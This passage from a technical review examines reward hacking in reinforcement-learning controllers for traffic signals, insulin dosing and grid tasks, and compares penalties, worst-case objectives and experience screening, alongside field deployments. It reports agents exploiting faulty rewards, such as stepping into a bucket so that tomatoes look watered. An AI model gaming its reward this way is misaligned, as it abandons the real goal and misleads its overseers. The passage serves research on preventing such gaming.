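Suppose human drivers block the slip road 1% of the time and a new policy otherwise drives as they do. D is 0.1 if the new policy blocks the road 2% of the time and 4.9 if it blocks it 50% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, the formula guarantees a true gain only if the proxy gain exceeds 0.08 standard deviations in the first case and 3.9 in the second. If the new policy does something the reference never does, D is infinite and there is no guarantee.

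Training therefore maximises the proxy reward minus λD, where λ is the strength of the penalty. There are too many traffic states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to classify whether a given state and action came from the policy being trained or the reference policy. When the network can easily distinguish the two, the policy being trained is reaching states or taking actions that are rare under the reference policy, and the penalty lowers its reward.

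### Why similar action probabilities are not enough

A simpler penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state. Developers commonly use it for language models, where a whole response can count as a single action, which makes the two kinds of penalty equivalent. In control, small differences in action can add up.

Suppose a traffic signal decides every 5 seconds whether to end a red light. The reference policy ends it with a probability of 5% each time, and the new policy with a probability of 0.5%. These probabilities differ by only 4.5 percentage points, but the average red lasts 100 seconds under the reference policy and 1,000 seconds under the new one, and the chance that a red lasts more than five minutes rises from 5% to 74%. A penalty on the share of time spent in each state would directly reflect this difference in durations.

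Laidlaw and colleagues saw the same effect in the insulin task. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no penalty of this simpler kind guarantees an improvement. For any scaling of the penalty, there is an environment where a policy improves the penalised proxy but earns less true reward than the reference.

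They tested both approaches on the merge, pandemic and insulin tasks described earlier, where training on the proxy alone had given very poor results. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. KL grows much more slowly than χ² when a policy does something the reference rarely does, so it penalizes such behavior less.

| Training | Motorway merge | Pandemic | Insulin |
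|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Penalty on action probabilities, KL | −1,330 | −12.20 | −73,400 |
| Penalty on action probabilities, χ² | −1,290 | −12.29 | −74,800 |
| Penalty on states and actions visited, KL | −1,250 | −11.73 | −48,900 |
| Penalty on states and actions visited, χ² | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 |
| Trained on the true objective | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

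Every penalty prevented the disaster, but the amount of improvement varied. The χ² penalty on states and actions achieved 84% of the possible improvement over the reference policy in the merge task and 86% in the insulin task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. Penalising action probabilities instead made the most difference in the insulin task, where it brought no improvement. In the merge task, it still achieved about 70%.

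These are best-case results, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty strength using the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well might train on it directly.

### Training against the worst plausible objective

Liu, Sun and Zheng start from the same definition but consider every objective that has a given correlation r with the proxy. Their method, Max-Min, finds the objective in this set that is worst for the current policy, then trains the policy to do as well as possible under it.

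The opponent's choice has a simple form. If all rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, any such objective consists of two parts:

objective = r × proxy + √(1−r²) × (a part uncorrelated with the proxy)

The opponent cannot alter the first part, which gives the policy a gain of r × p. It chooses the second part to penalise whatever the new policy does more often than the reference. The most it can take away depends on how much of the distance D the proxy gain does not account for:

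worst true gain = r × p − √(1−r²) × √(D² − p²)

With r = 0.6 and D = 4, a proxy gain of 3.5 guarantees a true gain of 0.55, whereas a proxy gain of 3 at the same distance could come with a true loss of 0.32. The policy may therefore move away from the reference, but only in ways that greatly increase the proxy reward.

A variant, Linear Max-Min, assumes that the objective is a weighted sum of known measurements, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, so the opponent can change only the weights. The table compares both versions with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Its worst-case column is in standard deviations, with the reference policy at 0 by definition.

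| Method | Merge, true reward | Merge, worst case | Pandemic, true reward | Insulin, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | 0 | −12.01 | −79,700 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | −666 | −19,600 | −12.84 | −49,700 |
| Max-Min | −750 | −268 | −11.01 | −48,200 |
| Linear Max-Min | −675 | −11,900 | −9.90 | not tested |

In the merge task, Max-Min's improvement in true reward was a quarter smaller than the older method's, but its worst case was far better. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if the real objective might resemble the opponent's. Max-Min trains on the worst-case measure, so its lead there is unsurprising. True reward is a more informative measure, and on it Max-Min did worse than the older method in the merge task, better in the pandemic task and about as well in the insulin task.

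The older method's worst case in the merge task was so poor partly because its second network had too little training. The method's policy spent about 0.04% of its time in situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the second network for longer halved that share, and the Max-Min policy spent no time in such situations.

Linear Max-Min's worst-case score fell when the true objective could include a measurement that the policy had not trained on. In the merge task, the worst score was 0.20 above the reference when the opponent could use only the measurements in the proxy, and 0.12 below it when the opponent could also use commute time. In the pandemic task, adding political cost lowered the score from 0.65 to −0.17. Like an ensemble of rewards, the method covers only the concerns included in its design.

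### Choosing the correlation

The designer has to supply r, and the results depend heavily on it. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. In the merge task, Max-Min beat the reference only at 0.3 and 0.4. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, it did so only at 0.7 and above. With penalty strengths matched to the same nine values, the older method beat the reference seven times in the merge task, twice in the pandemic task and six times in the insulin task.

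They selected the value of r with the best worst-case score, which does not require the true reward. This gave 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 for the three tasks, and each choice beat the reference. The result is encouraging, but three tasks are few. Scores at different values of r are also not strictly comparable, because a higher r excludes more of the harmful objectives.

They also suggest estimating r from a sample that someone has scored on the true objective. With 30 independent observations and a measured correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.73. With 400 observations, it narrows to 0.42 to 0.57. Successive observations at a junction are not independent, so a traffic engineer would need more of them for the same precision.

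### When no penalty strength works

The penalty has to be strong enough to discourage hacking but weak enough to allow real improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) point out in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that these two requirements can conflict.

Suppose each policy is scored by its proxy reward minus λ times its distance from the reference policy. The reference earns a proxy reward of 10, a good policy earns 14 at a distance of 4, and a hacking policy earns 30 at a distance of 6. The good policy beats the reference only if 14 − 4λ > 10, so λ must be below 1. It beats the hacking policy only if 14 − 4λ > 30 − 6λ, so λ must be above 8, and no value meets both conditions. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 24, the good policy would score highest for any λ between 0.8 and 1.

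In June 2026, Opryshko and colleagues checked this in four small grid-based tasks. In one, an agent waters tomatoes but can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. For each of ten training runs, they compared a safe reference policy, a hacking policy and a policy trained on the true objective. The table gives the percentage of runs in which at least one value of λ ranked the policy trained on the true objective above the other two. The policies either chose actions randomly, with better actions more likely, or took the best action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise.

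| Policies and distance | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly best action, χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly best action, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no value of λ worked in any run. Overall, one existed in 26% of cases.

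An important limitation of the test is that Opryshko and colleagues ranked existing policies and did not train any with the penalty. Such training might find a fourth policy that improves on the reference without hacking, even if it falls short of the best. Laidlaw and colleagues had trained with the penalty in a similar tomato task, where it raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17, above the 8.54 they got by training on the true objective. The versions of the task and the reference policies differ, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the problem is less common than the table implies.

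### Screening new experience

Opryshko and colleagues propose modification-considering value learning (MCVL), which selects the experiences the controller may learn from instead of penalising distance from a reference policy. The controller first trains on data without reward hacking and learns to predict the immediate reward and long-run value of its actions.

When a later reward differs clearly from the prediction, MCVL makes two copies of the controller. One trains for a while with the new experience and the other without it. MCVL then runs both in simulation and scores them with the original predictions. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, MCVL discards that experience.

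The tests of MCVL covered the four grid tasks and three simulated robots with artificial faults in their rewards. One robot arm, for example, received 50 points for holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps. Ordinary learners exploited the faults, but MCVL performed about as well in all seven tasks as a controller trained on the true objective. On the robots, it made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

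Much of the benefit came from the initial data. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the screening and kept using the original reward predictions, the controller still matched the best performance in five of the seven tasks. Without any initial training, MCVL did no better than an ordinary learner.

The method also fails if the predictions already contain the fault, as Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge. A traffic-signal reward that leaves out the harm from switching does so from the start of training, so the controller learns to predict it accurately. No reward then differs much from its prediction, and MCVL admits every experience without a check. The method is better suited to sudden faults. If a parked lorry hid a queue from the camera that measures the reward while other detectors still registered the cars, the reward would be much higher than predicted, and MCVL would check the experience.

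### Choosing a reference for a traffic signal

A traffic engineer usually already has a trusted policy, such as the existing timetable. Suppose the invented junction has run on fixed 30-second greens. If a new policy ends greens after 5 seconds, which the reference policy never does, the distance D is infinite and the penalty rules the new policy out. But if demand rises to 1,500 vehicles an hour, the junction needs 35-second greens to relieve congestion, and the penalty rules those out too because the reference policy never holds a green that long.

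A broader reference policy would help. If it alternates between eight timetables, with greens from 15 to 120 seconds, and spends equal time on each, a policy that always uses one of them has a D of at most √7, or about 2.6. At a correlation of 0.6, that policy needs a proxy gain of about 2.1 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true gain. The engineer should leave out 5-second greens, because including them would also lower D for a policy that flickers.

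The guarantee also has a ceiling. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that it can never promise a true gain larger than

D × (1 − √(1−r²))/r

At a correlation of 0.6, this is a third of D. The guaranteed improvement is therefore small for a policy that barely departs from the reference, however high its proxy reward. The actual improvement may be larger, as it was in the insulin task, but that is not guaranteed.

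Staying close to the reference policy also does not correct its faults. If the old timetable makes pedestrians wait three minutes, a policy near it will probably do the same, and this will not count as reward hacking. Preference-based reward repair depends less on having a good reference, because it uses the reference mainly as a comparison for people to judge. A penalty on distance from the reference treats it as the standard of acceptable behaviour, so the engineer should check the reference's longest waits and pedestrian delays before training begins.

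## Evidence from field deployments and literature reviews

Nearly all the traffic evidence so far comes from simulators. Fewer accounts describe AI-controlled signals on public roads, and most of these come from the companies that sell the systems or the cities that bought them.

### Manchester and Cambridge

The Manchester controller later managed real traffic, according to Cabrejas Egea and colleagues, some of whom worked for its developer, Vivacity Labs. A companion paper, *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (2020), acknowledges the local transport authority's help with the deployment. According to the company, now called VivaCity, the system went live in early 2020 and was running three neighbouring junctions in Salford by September. By 2021, a single learned controller was choosing the phases at five junctions along a main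 road, according to the company's article in Highways News, *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*. At one junction, the system ran from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. without constant human monitoring, and software alerted staff to problems.

The controllers trained in simulation before they went live. Searles reports in *Green means go* that David Watts, an engineer at the transport authority, said this kind of control can be very flexible and still keep all safety-critical features. Watts added that the pandemic had limited opportunities to compare it with existing systems.

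VivaCity's early results showed 30% shorter journeys on key routes. In a later article, the company reported an average 23% reduction in journey times through a junction. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local government programme, traces the 23% figure to one Salford junction in 2021, although trials ran at 15 junctions in Greater Manchester over four years.

The size of such gains depends on how well engineers had tuned the old system. According to the company, the performance of SCOOT, a British system that coordinates groups of signals, often declines by up to 30% over time because recalibrating it is slow and expensive. If that means journeys take 30% longer, recalibration alone would shorten them by 23%. The company does not say in its articles when the signals it used for comparison were last recalibrated.

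In a stricter test in Cambridge, the learned system gave motor traffic similar journey times to a recalibrated version of MOVA. The Cambridge junction may have had less room for improvement than the Salford one, but the result suggests that part of the Salford gain came from replacing an outdated calibration.

The Cambridge team planned to measure average waits for pedestrians and cyclists, according to Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation* (2021). Connecting Cambridgeshire's later summary describes significant benefits for walking and cycling but gives no waiting times. An outside evaluator also compared the system with MOVA, but the main findings VivaCity lists are about the accuracy and detail of its sensors. VivaCity judges its system mainly by vehicle delay, and its articles do not identify the reward used to train the deployed controllers.

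### The San Anselmo pilot

The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a pilot at the busiest junction in Marin County. An AI controller began controlling the signals in August 2025 and reduced time spent in traffic by about 30%.

The controller does not appear to use reinforcement learning. It tracks vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians with cameras, simulates upcoming traffic up to ten times a second, and picks the best allowable signal plan. Its maker, Roundabout Technologies, similarly says on the website of its investor, Y Combinator (*Roundabout Technologies*), that the system simulates every possible signal state and chooses the one with the lowest waiting times. Both descriptions are of a search carried out in real time, and neither mentions a policy learned through earlier trial and error.

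A search can still be myopic if its simulations cover only the next few seconds. Neither description includes the system's planning horizon.

The evidence for the 30% figure is weak. The federal entry relies on a television news story, *San Anselmo using AI-controlled traffic lights at busy intersection* (Ramos, 2025). A local newspaper article, republished by Governing as *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?*, cites an initial analysis by Roundabout Technologies, which found that waits fell by over 30% at peak hours. A town official called the data imperfect and said the town was repeating its traffic study for a like-for-like comparison. In KTVU's *One Bay Area town is improving traffic with AI*, the town's public works director, Sean Condry, gave a lower estimate of about 25% for the afternoon peak.

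Condry also said that the system saves 90 hours a day across 65,000 vehicles, which is 5 seconds per vehicle. If 5 seconds were 30% of the original delay, the average delay would have been 17 seconds, yet he described typical delays of a few minutes. Perhaps the 90 hours cover only peak periods, while the 65,000 vehicles are a whole day's traffic. In that case, the 30% reduction does not apply to the whole day.

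### Other recent projects

The reported results of a pilot on State Route 68 in Monterey County, California, include both a benefit and a drawback. The county's transport agency, TAMC, switched on an adaptive signal system from Miovision in May 2026. Miovision set limits on the system with advice from Caltrans, the state transport department, which monitors the signals and adjusts the limits. TAMC's slides, *State Route 68 Corridor Operations Evaluation* (2026), do not specify whether the system uses reinforcement learning.

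Early results showed shorter travel times on the main road and longer delays on side streets. A reward dominated by main-road traffic would produce this pattern, but engineers also accept it when they coordinate signals along a main road. The slides therefore do not show whether the extra delay was a fault or was intended.

The travel times are also uncertain. A morning-peak drive along the westbound route took 43 minutes 48 seconds on a day in March and 38 minutes 8 seconds on a day in May, 13% less. An afternoon drive took 28 minutes 56 seconds before and 33 minutes 9 seconds after, over 14% more, but another slide lists shorter afternoon times in both directions. Travel times can vary from day to day for many reasons, and TAMC expects a fuller study from Miovision.

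Hayward, another Californian city, installed adaptive signals on one road in May 2025 and on a second road later. The City of Hayward's *Smart tech improving traffic flow on Tennyson Road, Winton Avenue/D Street* (2026) reports better traffic flow but does not name the control method.

Some research papers that sound like field trials report simulation results. In *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) report 4.9% to 19.9% less delay than under vehicle-actuated control. They tested the controllers in a simulator calibrated with real traffic data from Coral Gables, Florida.

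### What changes between the simulator and the street

*Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) describes a field test at four junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The controller had much less information than a simulator can provide, such as the position of every vehicle. It used model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best signal timings from a mathematical model of traffic. This method does not learn from a reward, but a learned controller would have the same practical problems.

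The cameras gave a good view only of the area near each junction, so the team measured approaching traffic with the camera at the junction upstream. Some detectors still gave poor data, and where the team had no good measurement, it entered a constant based on past traffic.

Missing data can cause endless waiting even if the reward is perfect. If a failed detector reports an empty lane, nothing in the controller's input favors giving that lane a green light, however long the real queue becomes. To someone at the junction, this looks the same as waiting caused by a badly specified reward. Testing the policy in a simulator with working sensors would not reveal the problem.

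Noisy data can cause unnecessary phase changes because, when two queues are nearly equal, small counting errors can repeatedly change which one seems longer. Wang's team averaged measurements over five minutes to avoid oscillation, then waited four minutes after each update before measuring again. This slows the response, since the measurements in a five-minute average are two and a half minutes old on average.

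Communication between the computer and the signals may also fail. The Chattanooga software checked that each new timing was valid before sending it. It changed only how the signal cycle was divided among the phases and restored the old timings after each session. With this kind of control, the signals can keep running the previous timings if a message is lost. A broken connection is more disruptive when the controller must request every phase change.

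Traffic demand also changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* trained one controller on a single traffic pattern and another on three. On a very different pattern, the controller trained on three still did better than vehicle-actuated control for most directions, but the one trained on a single pattern caused more delay for eastbound traffic. The vehicle-actuated signal had an advantage because it was retimed for each pattern. The study left sensor failures to future work.

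Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, found a smaller effect of the same kind. They trained controllers on peak traffic in a simulation of five junctions in Taoyuan, Taiwan. In peak traffic, one version averaged 250 seconds per trip, compared with 266 under max-pressure control. In quieter traffic it averaged 130 seconds, slightly worse than max-pressure at 127 and a fixed timetable at 129. Randomly varying the share of turning vehicles during training reduced the quiet-period average to 124 seconds.

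Even measuring the results of a field test is difficult. The Chattanooga experiment ran for two hours around midday on four days in June 2021. Between noon and 1 p.m., average delay was about 23% lower than in either the week before or the week after. The team compared only with those two weeks because demand patterns were still changing. The overall reduction was 45% when calculated from a different source of vehicle data.

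Energy use fell by only 1% to 5% in the same hour, much less than delay. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the objective, which covered flow and delay but not energy. Delay was a useful proxy for energy here, since both fell, but estimating the energy saving from the reduction in delay would have given far too high a figure.

### What average delay can hide

The table summarises the deployments with enough detail to compare. The Chattanooga figure is for the hour from noon.

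| Place | Control method | Main result | Limits kept | Pedestrian delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Manchester | Reinforcement learning | Journeys 23% to 30% shorter | Safety-critical signal functions | Not given |
| Cambridge | Same system | Similar to recalibrated MOVA | Fixed phase order available | Not given |
| San Anselmo | Simulation of possible signal states | About 30% less time in traffic | Allowable signal plans only | Not given |
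| State Route 68 | Not stated | Faster main road, slower side streets | Limits set with Caltrans | Not given |
| Chattanooga | Model predictive control | About 23% less delay | Only the division of the cycle changed | Not given |

None of these accounts gives the number of phase changes per hour or the longest individual wait. Average delay alone cannot rule out flickering or endless waiting. Suppose 1,000 drivers each waited 30 seconds under the old signals. A new controller cuts the wait to 20 seconds for 980 of them but makes the other 20, all on a side road, wait five minutes. The average wait still falls by about 15%, to 25.6 seconds.

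Average delay is a better indicator of flickering when traffic is heavy, because the junction has no spare capacity. A reliable fall in peak-hour delay is therefore some evidence that the lights were not flickering badly at that time, but it is little evidence about quieter hours.

No account of these deployments describes a learned controller switching rapidly back and forth between phases on a public road. Huang and colleagues warn that controllers that repeatedly choose between keeping and ending a phase often oscillate unpredictably, but their experiments ran in simulation. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, because nobody published the counts that would reveal such switching.

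The number of sites is also small. Even if someone had checked all 15 junctions in the Greater Manchester trials and found no flickering, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the junctions were independent. They had the same developer and similar software, so they provide even less information about other systems.

### What researchers reward

Only two of the 44 papers reviewed by Zhang and colleagues counted travellers outside private vehicles in their rewards. One included pedestrian waiting time among six weighted terms, and the other counted everyone affected by delay, including pedestrians and public transport passengers.

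Queue length alone was the most common reward, used in 11 papers according to the review's text and 12 according to its table. Five more papers combined it with waiting time. Two included emissions. Only one explicitly penalized changing phase, although another included a term for the condition of the lights, which may serve a similar purpose.

Realistic dead time and a long enough horizon can make a switching penalty unnecessary, so leaving one out is not necessarily a mistake. The review's tables of rewards do not list dead times or discount factors, so they cannot show how many of the 44 controllers had an incentive to flicker.

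The review also shows that this research is still far from use on real streets. The traffic simulator is named in 43 of the 44 papers and unspecified in the other.

### Sanity checks for a reward

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021) examines whether the rewards used for self-driving cars make sense. Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 published papers. They tried to reconstruct the whole reward and task for ten of these papers, usually by corresponding with the researchers, which suggests that the published descriptions were often incomplete.

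One check is whether the reward ranks two outcomes in the same order as people do. Another is whether the reward has loopholes that encourage behaviour nobody wants. Other checks cover missing considerations and a tolerance of risk that people would reject. Knox and colleagues found several widespread patterns of poor reward design.

The ranking check is easy to apply to a queue penalty. Suppose 600 drivers pass through a junction in an hour, and the reward subtracts 1 for every second each vehicle waits. If every driver waits 60 seconds, the total penalty is 36,000. If 599 drivers wait 54 seconds each and one waits the full hour, the total is 35,946. The reward ranks the second outcome higher, but most people would probably not make one driver wait an hour to save each of the others 6 seconds.

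The same check can show what the reward leaves out. The queue penalty gives the same score to two versions of the hour with identical queues, even if one has 100 phase changes and the other has 400, or if pedestrians wait one minute in one and ten minutes in the other. If someone prefers one version, the reward is missing something they care about.

These comparisons need only arithmetic because someone has already identified the bad outcome. Finding unknown loopholes is much harder. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages unwanted behaviour. The review found no other comprehensive method for validating rewards and called for an automatic one, which could begin by generating critical driving scenarios.

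A reward that fails a sanity check may still train a good controller. The learner may never find the loophole, or the signal hardware may block it. Four of the nine faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues tested did no visible damage as the networks grew. Reviews of published rewards therefore cannot show how often controllers fail. To estimate that, researchers would have to report every controller they trained, including the unsuccessful ones, and count phase changes and long waits for each.
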